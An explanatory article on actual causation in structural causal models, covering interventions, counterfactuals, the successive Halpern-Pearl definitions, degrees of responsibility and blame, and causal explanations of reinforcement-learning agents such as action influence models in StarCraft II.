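# Actual Causes in Explanations of Learned Agents: Interventions, Counterfactuals, Tractability and Normality

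## What do intervention and counterfactual mean in a causal model?

An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion, such as the faulty brakes behind one crash. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over what makes an event an actual cause. Computer scientists took up the question once they had models precise enough to test proposed answers, and some now use the idea to explain learned agents, which are programs that learned how to act from data or trial and error instead of following rules someone wrote. The operator of a delivery robot that turns back halfway through its round may want to know which event led to that, and can't find out from statistics on how often such robots turn back.

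The usual way to find causes is to ask what would have happened had some event been different, and to compute the answer in a structural causal model. This is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. In large worlds, the search for causes can take exponentially long, and the standard definitions count many more events as causes than people would. Both problems come from how the definitions use interventions and counterfactuals.

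### Variables, equations and contexts

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, divides the variables of a model M into exogenous variables, whose values come from factors outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values come from the model's equations. Each equation works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. If X := U + Y, then changing Y changes X, but it doesn't follow that changing X would change Y.

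Halpern considers only acyclic models, in which the variables can be ordered so that none affects an earlier one. A context u assigns a value to every background variable. Given a context, working through the variables in this order gives each modelled variable exactly one value. The notation (M, u) ⊨ D = 1 means that D has the value 1 in model M and context u.

Take a delivery robot that returns to its dock if its battery is low or it is raining. Let B = 1 mean that the battery is low, R = 1 that it is raining, and D = 1 that the robot docks. The model has three equations:

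- B := U_B
- R := U_R
- D := B or R

U_B and U_R stand for whatever drained the battery and whatever brought the rain, which the model doesn't describe further. The first two equations are included because Halpern's causal statements concern only modelled variables, so the battery and the rain need their own equations to be candidates for causes. Some authors would leave these equations out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), for instance, treats the knob on a gas grill as an exogenous variable even though it is part of the story.

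*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) adds chance to the model described so far, through a probability distribution over the background variables. Suppose the battery is low on a tenth of days and it rains on a fifth of days, independently. There are four possible contexts. The last two columns of the table show what the robot would do in each if somebody had set the battery's level by hand.

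| Context | Chance | Does the robot dock? | With the battery set to full | With the battery set to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full battery, dry | 0.72 | no | no | yes |
| Low battery, dry | 0.08 | yes | no | yes |
| Full battery, rain | 0.18 | yes | yes | yes |
| Low battery, rain | 0.02 | yes | yes | yes |

### Seeing, doing and imagining

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever its equation would have given. Setting the battery to full, B ← 0, produces a new model by replacing the equation B := U_B in M with B := 0. The other equations and the context stay the same. Halpern writes [B ← 0](D = 1) for the statement that the robot would dock if the battery were set to full. The statement is true in a context u when the new model's equations give D = 1 in that context, which he writes as (M, u) ⊨ [B ← 0](D = 1).

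The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an intervention with a gas grill. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match controls the flame regardless of the gas. This affects the meat, which depends on the flame, but doesn't move the gas knob. Randomised drug trials aim to do the same by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer have their usual influence on who takes it.

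We can ask three questions about the robot's battery and docking, and they have different answers. Someone who reads in the log that the robot docked learns something about its battery, because docking and a low battery tend to occur together. The robot docks on 28 per cent of days, and the battery is low on 10 per cent of days, all of them docking days. So the chance of a low battery, given that the robot docked, is 0.1/0.28, or about 36 per cent. If a technician instead carries the robot to its dock, the chance of a low battery stays at 10 per cent, because the intervention on D cuts D off from its usual causes and carrying the robot doesn't drain its battery.

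Suppose instead that the technician intervenes on the battery. The robot is certain to dock if the battery is low, but if the battery is full it docks only if it rains, which has a chance of 0.2. Setting the battery to low rather than full therefore raises the chance of docking by 0.8.

Plain observation would have given the same two numbers in this case, since the robot docks on all days with a low battery and on a fifth of the others. The results match because nothing in the model influences both the battery and the rain. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example where observation and intervention give different results. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Suppose treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40 per cent of the population, and treatment 1 only the youngest 20 per cent. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0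 recovers, because they are all too old, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 do. Yet giving everybody treatment 0 would cure twice as many people as giving everybody treatment 1. An analyst who ranked the treatments by such records would get the order backwards, however many records there were.

The third question is about one occasion. Suppose that yesterday the battery was low, it was raining, and the robot docked. Would it have docked with a full battery? It would have, because the rain was enough to make it dock. The effect of 0.8 is correct as an average but useless for this case. It is the share of days that are dry, and the battery determines whether the robot docks only on those days.

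Researchers often describe these as three levels of a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Bareinboim and colleagues label the matching activities seeing, doing and imagining. Their driving example shows that questions at the second and third levels can sound alike. "Will braking hard avoid an accident?" is about an intervention, while "Did braking hard prevent the accident?" is about what would have happened if the driver had not braked hard. Explanations of behaviour need answers to counterfactual questions like the latter.

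### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. When the context is known in full, as with yesterday's battery and rain, one intervenes and reads off the result. Usually some of it is hidden, and the computation takes three steps, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out under their usual names:

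1. Abduction: use what was observed to infer the background variables.
2. Action: carry out the intervention on the model.
3. Prediction: solve the altered equations with the inferred background.

Suppose the log records only that the robot docked, and the operator wonders whether a full battery would have kept it out on its round. In the abduction step, docking rules out the full-battery, dry context. The other three had probabilities of 0.08, 0.18 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum, 0.28, gives about 0.29, 0.64 and 0.07. The action step sets B to 0, meaning a full battery. In the prediction step, the robot stays out only in the context that originally had a low battery and no rain, so the probability that a full battery would have kept it out is about 0.29.

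Had the operator skipped abduction and asked how likely the robot is to stay out on an arbitrary day with a full battery, the answer would have been 0.8. The figures differ because docking is evidence of rain. The counterfactual answer also depends on what else the log shows. If it shows a low battery as well as the docking, the chance of rain goes back to 0.2 and the chance of staying out is 0.8. If it shows rain too, the chance of staying out is zero. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that the same procedure also answers questions about seeing, if the action step is left empty, and about doing, if abduction is left empty.

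*When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) calls abduction the most computationally intensive step, since it requires running the model in reverse, from outcomes to the background that produced them. This is trivial with two yes-or-no variables, but for a self-driving car it means recovering the state of a street. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of generating video of what follows a driving manoeuvre. The first uses only the recent past and an alternative action. The second answers the counterfactual question about a particular drive, because it also uses footage of what actually happened next, so that the other road users in the imagined scene move as they really did.

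This definition assumes that the actual and the imagined case share the same background, but other definitions are possible. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts the interventional reading, which keeps the background and changes an equation, with the backtracking reading, which keeps the equations and traces the difference back to a changed background. Suppose that cold fronts both drain the robot's battery and bring rain. On the interventional reading, "had the battery been full" means that someone charged it. The front still came, it still rained, and the robot still docked. On the backtracking reading, the battery would have been full because there was no cold front, so the weather may well have been dry and the robot would have stayed out.

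Park, Yang and Icard (2026) go further in *Counterfactual spaces* and argue that a theory of counterfactuals doesn't need interventions at all. They point out that people ask two different questions about a student who skipped a revision class and failed: whether the student would have passed if forced to attend, and whether the student would have passed if observed to attend. They also object that the standard approach requires the factual and counterfactual worlds to be as similar as possible, when it could leave open how much they share.

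For finding causes, the interventional reading of counterfactuals has a clear advantage because it isolates what the battery contributed from everything that tends to come along with a flat battery. Most work on agents has also adopted this reading. For example, *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) replaces only the equation for the agent's action and leaves the other equations and the background unchanged. How safe it is to assume the same background depends on the setting. In a simulator, one can save the random seed and rerun the episode with one thing changed, but for a robot on a street, nobody can check the assumption directly.

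### General and actual causation

Philosophers distinguish general causation, also called type causation, from actual or token causation. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. "Thirty years of heavy smoking caused this man's lung cancer" is a claim about actual causation, and it could be false even though the general claim is true. *Type and Token Causality* connects the distinction to two uses in machine learning. General causal knowledge is used for prediction, while actual causation is used to explain past events or assign blame for them. The essay's example is an agent pushing a block in a room with obstacles. Every obstacle can affect where the block ends up, but on a given push most of them are too far away to matter. This is called context-specific independence, meaning that a variable that can affect the outcome in some states makes no difference to it in others.

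Actual causation differs from general causation even when a model describes a single case, so the model's equations alone don't identify the actual causes. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) illustrates this with an example in which Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy doesn't, though either throw would have broken it. The equation for the window includes both children's throws and covers only that afternoon, yet nobody would call Billy a cause of the damage. Similarly, R appears in the robot's docking equation even on dry days. The entry uses "influence" for the relation that the equation records, so whether it rains influences whether the robot docks. Causation in the strict sense holds between particular events, so a test for it has to use the values that the variables actually took.

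The oldest such test comes from the law, where an event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In Halpern's notation, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in (M, u) if X = x and φ both hold in (M, u) and, for some other value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ, where ¬φ means φ does not occur. The test holds no other variable fixed, so whatever depends on X can change with it.

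The low battery is a but-for cause of the docking on a dry day, and the rain is one on a rainy day when the battery is full. On a dry day with a full battery, the robot stays out, and the full battery and the dry weather are both but-for causes of that, since a change in either would have sent the robot home. The test can therefore count even uneventful conditions as causes. When the battery is low and it is raining, neither is a but-for cause of the docking. Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause was designed to fill this gap. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under each of the three versions of that definition, so a positive result from the simpler test is reliable.

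### An agent's run as a causal model

The robot so far makes one decision a day. Learned agents usually make long series of them, and the standard description of their situation is the Markov decision process. Bareinboim and colleagues give the textbook definition, which has four parts:

- a set of states, each a description of the agent's surroundings at one moment;
- a set of actions;
- a transition probability T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
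- a reward R(s, a), the immediate payoff for taking action a in state s.

The process is "Markov" because, given the current state and action, what happens next does not depend on anything earlier. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent chooses action a in state s. Reinforcement learning methods search for a policy that collects a lot of reward, either by trial and error or from recorded data. In many problems the process is partially observable, meaning that the agent cannot see the whole state and has to act on partial observations and its memory of earlier ones.

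"Dock if the battery is low or it is raining" is itself a small policy. It was also one of the three equations of the causal model, and this carries over to agents of any size. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, show that any partially observable process, together with a policy, can take the form of a structural causal model of a whole trajectory, the sequence of states, observations and actions in one run. Leaving observations aside, each time step t contributes two equations:

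- A_t := f_π(S_t, U_A,t), the policy, which turns the state into an action;
- S_t+1 := f(S_t, A_t, U_S,t), the environment, which turns state and action into the next state.

The U terms are background variables that account for all the randomness, such as a gust of wind or the agent's own coin flips when its policy is random. If the agent sees only part of the state, the history of its observations and actions replaces S_t in the first equation. The model is acyclic because no step affects an earlier one.

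A run unrolled in this way allows several kinds of intervention. We can overwrite a single action, for example by making the robot carry on at step 12, and let the policy take over again from step 13. We can change a feature of the state, such as the battery reading, and see whether the action changes. We can also replace the policy equation at every step, which is how Buesing and colleagues represent running a different agent in the same world. Bareinboim and colleagues do this in a toy model of a shop's inventory, where each day has one equation for the stock, one for the manager's order and one for the profit. Replacing only the order equation with a better rule raises the expected daily profit from 0.1 to 0.82.

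The equations contain more information than the transition and reward tables. A table fitted to another decision-maker's records may describe only what occurs together, as the clinic's records did. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any model with the causal structure of a Markov decision process, there is another with the same observed transitions and rewards that responds differently to interventions. A table of what follows each action when the agent itself intervenes is enough for planning, but it still does not show how the same run would have gone after a different action. That requires the functions and the background terms, and where chance is involved, several choices of these can fit the same table.

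Buesing and colleagues apply the counterfactual steps to a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The grid is ten tiles by ten, a run lasts 50 steps, and at every step each tile has a 90 per cent chance of appearing empty to the agent, whatever is on it. The moves follow fixed rules, so the important background variable is the starting layout. Abduction here means inferring that layout from the incomplete record of one run, so that a different policy can then be tried on the same puzzle. With one variable for each tile at each step, a single run of this small game has 5,000 state variables, and each of them is a candidate when someone asks what caused the agent to get stuck.

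## When does one event count as the actual cause of another?

An analyst could run the but-for test on each of those 5,000 variables. Every event that passed would be a cause, but the test would miss causes that had a backup, as in cases of overdetermination and preemption.

In overdetermination, two or more events each suffice for the outcome, so removing one does not change the outcome. The delivery robot with a low battery in the rain is an example.

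In preemption, one event produces the outcome and thereby stops a backup from doing so. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so neither throw passes the but-for test. Yet almost everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, so a good definition has to count only Suzy's throw as a cause.

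### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The 2015 definition by Halpern keeps the but-for test but lets the person applying it freeze some variables at the values they actually had. A candidate cause X = x can be one event or several events together. It is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of other modelled variables, whose actual values are w, and an alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. In words, if X had been different while everything in W stayed as it actually was, φ would not have happened.
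- AC3: No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

W is the witness set. If it is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test. AC3 excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When a cause consists of several events, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use a different kind of case to defend freezing variables as more than a trick for getting the right answer about Suzy. Suppose that an applicant's gender affects a loan decision in two ways, through salary and through a prejudice about how reliably the applicant will repay. To find out whether gender mattered through salary, one changes the gender and holds the perceived reliability at its actual value, so that any change in the decision comes through salary.

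### The rock-throwing case step by step

The simplest model of the story has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS := ST or BT. This is the robot's docking equation with new labels. Nothing in it records whose rock hit, so no definition that relies on the model alone can treat the two children differently. The usual remedy is to add SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact:

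- SH := ST
- BH := BT and not SH
- BS := SH or BH

The table gives the result of solving these equations in the context where both children throw.

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails because Billy's rock hits when she doesn't throw. In the third row, Billy's rock misses, as it actually did, and the bottle survives. So {BH} is a witness set, and Suzy's throw is a cause. The same method doesn't work for Billy, because his throw would matter only if SH were held at 0. Suzy's rock did hit, so SH can only be held at 1, and the bottle then shatters whatever Billy does.

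The third row describes a strange situation in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. Halpern allows it because people who blame Suzy argue this way, pointing out that her rock hit and Billy's didn't. Normality is meant to settle questions such as whether these odd alternatives should count.

One might also object that SH and BH write the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, reply with a version in which the variables are indexed by time and no equation mentions who threw. Let T_t mean that somebody throws at time t, H_t that a rock hits the bottle then, and BS_t that the bottle is in pieces by then. At every time step, the same two equations apply:

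- H_t := T_t and not BS_t−1
- BS_t := BS_t−1 or H_t

Suzy throws at time 1 and Billy at time 2. Nothing hits the bottle at time 2, because it is already broken, so H_2 is 0. If we hold H_2 at 0 and remove the throw at time 1, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause again. It counts as a cause even though it made no difference to whether the bottle ended up broken, or to anything that followed from that. An agent's unrolled run has the same form as this example, with the same equations at each step.

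Halpern and Pearl conclude that to argue that one event rather than another caused an outcome, we need a variable whose value would have been different if the other event had been the cause. In a murder trial with two gunmen, this variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. For an agent, it has to be something that the log or the simulator records.

### Causes and parts of causes

In the robot's case of overdetermination, the only variables are the battery, the rain and the docking. If we set the battery to full, the robot still docks, whether or not we hold the rain fixed. It also still docks if we change only the rain. If we change both, it stays out on its round. The pair "low battery and rain" therefore meets AC2, and since neither event does so alone, it also meets AC3. Under the modified definition, the pair is the cause, and the low battery and the rain are each only part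 of it.

Another robot docks only if its battery is low and it is raining. Here each event is a but-for cause, and each is a cause on its own. The older versions of the definition call both events causes for both robots, so they don't distinguish the two cases. Halpern concedes that calling each event a cause also counts in favour of the older versions, and adds that the everyday word "cause" often corresponds to "part of a cause" in the modified definition.

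The verdict can change when the model describes how the decision comes about. Suppose that the first robot's program checks the battery and looks at the rain sensor only if the battery is fine. Let N mean that the robot gets as far as the rain check and finds rain:

- N := R and not B
- D := B or N

The robot docks on exactly the same days as before. But on a rainy day with a low battery, N is 0, because the program never reached the rain check. Holding N at 0 and setting the battery to full keeps the robot out, so the low battery is a cause by itself and the rain isn't part of any cause. This makes the case one of preemption rather than overdetermination. Halpern makes the same point about a forest fire with two sources, lightning and an arsonist's match, and regards it as a strength, because somebody who puts the mechanism into the model cares how the outcome came about. It also means that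 two agents can behave identically in every situation and still act from different causes, so no amount of data on which inputs lead to which actions can settle what caused an agent's decision.

### Three versions and the cases behind them

The first definition, from 2001, was more permissive about the witness set W, allowing it to take any values, including ones that never occurred. One could show that the low battery caused the docking by supposing that the weather was dry, since the docking would then depend on the battery.

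This freedom would also make Billy's throw a cause, since one could imagine that Suzy didn't throw. The 2001 version therefore adds a sufficiency condition as the second half of AC2. With X at its actual value and W at its imagined values, φ must still occur, even if any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and BH is reset to its actual value of 0.

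Hopkins and Pearl then found a case that the 2001 definition gets wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. A's loading shouldn't count as a cause of the death, since nobody fired that gun. But it qualifies under the 2001 definition because, if B had shot and C hadn't, the prisoner would have died if A loaded the gun and lived if A didn't. The 2005 version excludes it by requiring sufficiency to hold even when only some of the variables in W are set to their imagined values. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the condition fails.

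No single case led to the 2015 version. Critics had produced a series of them, all of which exploited the freedom to imagine things that didn't happen:

- A bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison, and the victim survives. Imagining the poison makes the antidote a cause of survival.
- A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights if at least two match. One switch is at 1 and the others are both at −1. Imagining that one of the matching pair had been at 1 makes the odd switch a cause of the light.
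- Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Adding a third candidate for whom nobody votes makes B's two supporters causes of A's victory, because one can imagine eight of A's voters defecting to the newcomer, after which every vote counts.

Defenders of the 2005 version had dealt with such cases by adding variables or excluding abnormal alternatives, but Halpern did not always find these fixes satisfactory. The modified version requires variables in the witness set to keep their actual values. This makes the sufficiency condition unnecessary, since holding variables at their actual values while leaving X alone changes nothing.

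| Candidate cause | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | cause | cause | cause |
| Billy's throw | no | no | no |
| Loading the gun nobody fired | cause | no | no |
| The lamp's odd switch | cause | cause | no |
| The antidote, with no poison | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Low battery, when it also rains | cause | cause | part of a cause |

Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones, so the modified definition only removes candidates, and sometimes it removes too many. In one example, five people on a ranch vote under a complicated rule that lets the first two decide the outcome if they agree. They do agree, but the modified definition counts only the first voter as a cause. Halpern's intuition is that both voters are causes, and to get that result the model needs extra variables that record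 which part of the rule applied.

There are also cases that all three versions get wrong. If the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good, the antidote is a cause of survival under all three. Halpern uses normality to address these cases.

Causation in this sense also isn't transitive, so A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. Halpern and Pearl give an example in which Billy is in hospital with a disease that isn't fatal, though two doses of the treatment would kill him. A doctor treats him on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't treat him again. Monday's treatment caused the lack of treatment on Tuesday, which caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment didn't cause him to be alive, because without it he would have lived whether or not Tuesday's doctor treated him. So an analyst who traces an agent's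 failure back step by step, finding a cause at each link, still has to test whether the first event caused the failure.

All of these verdicts depend on the model. If the model of Billy's illness had a variable for each of a hundred doctors who might have treated him and didn't, each omission would be a cause of his staying ill. Halpern and Pearl defend this dependence, arguing that it rightly directs debate to which model describes the situation better, but they have no general theory of how to choose a model.

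### Degrees of causation

The definitions so far give yes-or-no answers. Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are graded, and they apply the but-for test when some of the context is unknown.

The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the event, given that both occurred. For the robot's low battery, it is P([B ← 0](D = 0) | B = 1 and D = 1), which is the 0.8 found earlier for a log that shows both a low battery and docking. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the event would have brought about the outcome, given that neither occurred. For the low battery, it is P([B ← 1](D = 1) | B = 0 and D = 0), which is 1 because a low battery always sends this robot home.

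The stubborn robot docks only when its battery is low and it is raining. For this robot, the probability that a low battery is necessary for docking is 1, because it never docks with a full battery. The probability of sufficiency is only 0.2, the chance of rain. For the other robot, a low battery is wholly sufficient but only fairly necessary.

Halpern and Pearl point out that necessity in this sense is related to actual causation but distinct from it. If we know every fact about the rock-throwing case, Suzy's throw has a probability of necessity of zero, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

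*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures how close an event came to being decisive. It defines an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose actual values must change before the outcome depends on the event. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. The low battery on a rainy day has a responsibility of 1/2, because it becomes decisive if one variable, the weather, changes to dry.

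Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman use the measure in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* to check hardware and software designs. If any one of a hundred states is enough to meet a requirement, each has a responsibility of 1/100, which suggests needless redundancy. A state with a responsibility of 1 is a single point of failure.

The measure counts variables set to values they did not actually take, so it uses the 2001 definition. The modified definition holds the variables in the witness set at their actual values, leaving no such changes to count, but the size of the smallest cause that contains an event can give the same information. That cause has two members in the robot's case and six in the 11–0 election.

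Responsibility also depends on the choice of model. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in the three-variable model, where her throw makes a difference only if Billy does not throw. It is 1 in the five-variable model, because holding BH at its actual value of 0 requires no change. If we exclude cases in which an accurate throw misses an intact bottle, the degree is again 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame for cases where the agent didn't know the facts. It is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, while each has a degree of blame of 1/10. One can also compute blame from what an agent should have known, as a court might for a doctor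 who overlooked a documented side effect. Neither measure accounts for intentions or available alternatives, so neither amounts to moral responsibility. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites evidence that the responsibility measure qualitatively matches how people share out responsibility.

### Rival definitions

One could simplify the HP definition by prescribing the witness set instead of searching for one. In 2001, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed picking one path from cause to effect and holding everything off it fixed. This handles Suzy and Billy, but Halpern shows that it misses causes that work through two paths at once. In the earlier example, a cold front both drains the robot's battery and brings rain, and it is a but-for cause of the docking. Yet if one follows the path through the battery and holds the rain fixed,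 the robot docks even without the front. The same is true if one follows the path through the rain and holds the battery fixed. The HP definition avoids this problem by allowing any witness set, including the empty one, but the search for one can take exponentially long.

Sander Beckers takes a different approach in a 2021 paper on causal sufficiency, which builds on the idea that a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. On this view, the low battery is a cause by itself even in the rain, because it alone suffices for docking.

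Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reaches nearly the same verdicts in a different way. Beckers objects that the debate has relied on intuitions about examples, which people don't always share, and has hardly asked what statements about actual causes are for. Beckers argues that they help people learn and communicate causal models. On this view, someone unsure of a model should also take seriously certain simpler versions of it, and X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on X = x in at least one of them.

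The simplification deletes an input from an equation. The equation then allows every result that some value of the deleted input could have produced, so it may return several possible values instead of one. A deletion is permitted only if it removes all of the input's influence on the equation's variable and the simplified model still determines what actually happened. In the rock-throwing model, one can delete BH from the equation for the bottle. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without Suzy's throw it might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is never a cause, because it makes no difference in the full model and every permitted deletion cuts its only route to the bottle.

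For the robot in the rain, this method gives a different result from the modified HP definition. Deleting the rain from the docking equation makes the docking depend on the battery, and deleting the battery makes it depend on the rain, so each event is a cause on its own.

Beckers's definition also applies where the same inputs can lead to different results. The model of an agent's run described earlier puts all chance into background variables, such as a gust of wind, but Beckers's models don't need these because an action can have more than one possible result. The new definition also corrects a flaw in the 2021 definition. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw and Billy breaks the bottle. If the model includes a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, the older definition counts her failure to throw as a cause of the breakage, and the new one doesn't. Beckers's rationale seems strongest when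 the model is in doubt. Someone who wrote the simulator knows its equations and has less reason to care what would follow if one of them were looser.

Halpern and Pass keep the HP idea but drop the causal model, requiring only some account of which counterfactuals are true. In their definition, A is a cause of B if (1) both are true, (2) there is some true statement C such that B would have been false had A been false and C still true, and (3) no weaker statement could take A's place. In causal models, if C may only list the values of variables, this definition is equivalent to the modified HP definition.

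The general version allows more kinds of causes than the HP definition, which handles only events of the form "this variable had this value" and combinations of them joined by "and". The general version also covers "one of the two sensors failed", claims about what somebody believed, and counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals. But we have to choose which statements may serve as C, and if we allow too many, the definition counts too many events as causes. For example, "at least one of the two rocks missed" is true of the rock-throwing case. If we may hold that statement fixed in a causal model, Billy's throw becomes a cause, because one way to keep the statement true without his throw is for Suzy's rock to miss.

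Halpern and Pass's definition also allows backtracking, where a change in one event implies a change in what led to it. If neither child felt like throwing in the most similar world where Billy doesn't throw, then the bottle survives in that world and Billy's throw counts as a cause. Adding the actual background conditions to C gives the usual result, that Billy's throw is not a cause.

The two definitions also disagree when the agent would have been unlikely to find the alternative that prevents the outcome. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse, and he runs away. Under the HP definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because he could have prevented it by entering the right code. Under the new definition, if C may only list values, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered had he stayed, so his running away is a cause if he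 knew the code but not if he would have guessed wrong. Halpern and Pass find this answer more reasonable, but for a one-digit code they prefer the HP answer, since Bob could have tried every digit. Learned agents often choose among a great many actions, so similar cases can arise for them. Under the HP definition, an agent's action is a cause of a failure whenever any alternative would have avoided it, however unlikely the agent was to find that alternative.

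## How are an agent's own decisions explained causally?

In most examples so far, an action was a possible cause of an outcome, such as a broken bottle. When someone asks why an agent acted as it did, the action is itself the outcome to be explained. In the model of an agent's run, the policy turns the state into an action, so the causes of the action must lie in the state, in the policy, or in whatever produced them. But someone who asks why the robot went home may also want to know what it would gain by going there, which comes after the action.

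"Why did the robot dock?" can therefore mean three different things. The table expresses each meaning as an intervention and gives the answer for a day when the battery was low and it was raining.

| Request | What changes | Outcome | Answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features of the state led to the action? | a feature of the state | the action | the low battery and the rain, either of which was enough |
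| What was the action expected to bring about? | the action | later states and rewards | a charged battery, where carrying on risked a breakdown |
| What would have led to a different action? | the state or earlier events, until the action changes | the action | a full battery and dry weather |

An explanation that mixes these requests can be true and still mislead. Suppose another robot docks at three o'clock every day, whatever its battery level. "It docked to charge" is true in the sense that docking charges the battery. But the robot would have docked even with a full battery, so the battery level did not influence its decision. Charging may explain why the robot has this policy, if its training rewarded it for staying charged, but that is a question about the training.

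### What an action is expected to achieve

Causal explanation of learned agents began with the expected effects of actions. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, introduced the action influence model, a structural causal model in which every arrow carries the name of an action. Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and train armies to destroy each other. It has nine state variables and four actions: building a supply depot, building a barracks, training soldiers and attacking. The method has four steps:

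1. A person draws the causal graph. The number of soldiers depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, for example, but only when the agent trains soldiers. Each variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it.
2. While the agent learns to play, a regression fits these equations to its recorded experience. Each recorded step updates only the equations for the action the agent took.
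3. To answer "why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the variables that bring reward, which here are destroyed enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, it reports only the first and last links.
4. To answer "why not that action?", the program uses the equations to estimate the situation in which the other action would have been best. It then reports how this differs from the actual situation.

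In one example, a player asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than a barracks. The agent had one depot, whereas it had three in the estimated situation where it would have built a barracks. The program's explanation is that more depots were desirable because the agent's goal was to destroy more units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the models could predict the agent's next action. They chose the action whose equation predicted the largest change, assuming that the agent does whatever has the most impact. In StarCraft II, accuracy was 95 per cent with the simplest regression. In four other standard test problems, the best of three regressions reached between 70 and 86 per cent. The lowest score was 57 per cent, for a simulated walking robot. Its actions are continuous (such as how hard to turn a joint) and don't fit a graph with one set of arrows per action.

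A study with 120 people compared a simpler and a more detailed version of these explanations with no explanation and with an older kind that names a variable the action is likely to increase. Participants watched the StarCraft II agent play, asked why it did or didn't take certain actions, and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. Those who saw the simpler causal explanations got about 68 per cent right, compared with 56 per cent for the older kind and 53 per cent for no explanation, and both differences were statistically significant. The more detailed version wasn't significantly better than either alternative, and none of the explanations significantly changed how much people trusted the agent.

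The explanations helped people predict this agent, but that doesn't make them accurate accounts of its decisions. Madumal and colleagues describe the model as an approximation of the environment relative to the agent's actions, and it has no equation for the policy. An agent that built a depot every three minutes regardless of its situation would get the same explanation, that it builds depots to destroy the enemy, because depots would still lead to soldiers and soldiers to victories.

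The method collects what lies along a chain of arrows without checking whether changing the first link would have changed the last, so it doesn't test for actual causes either. As Billy's treatment in hospital showed, the first event in a causal chain need not be a cause of the last.

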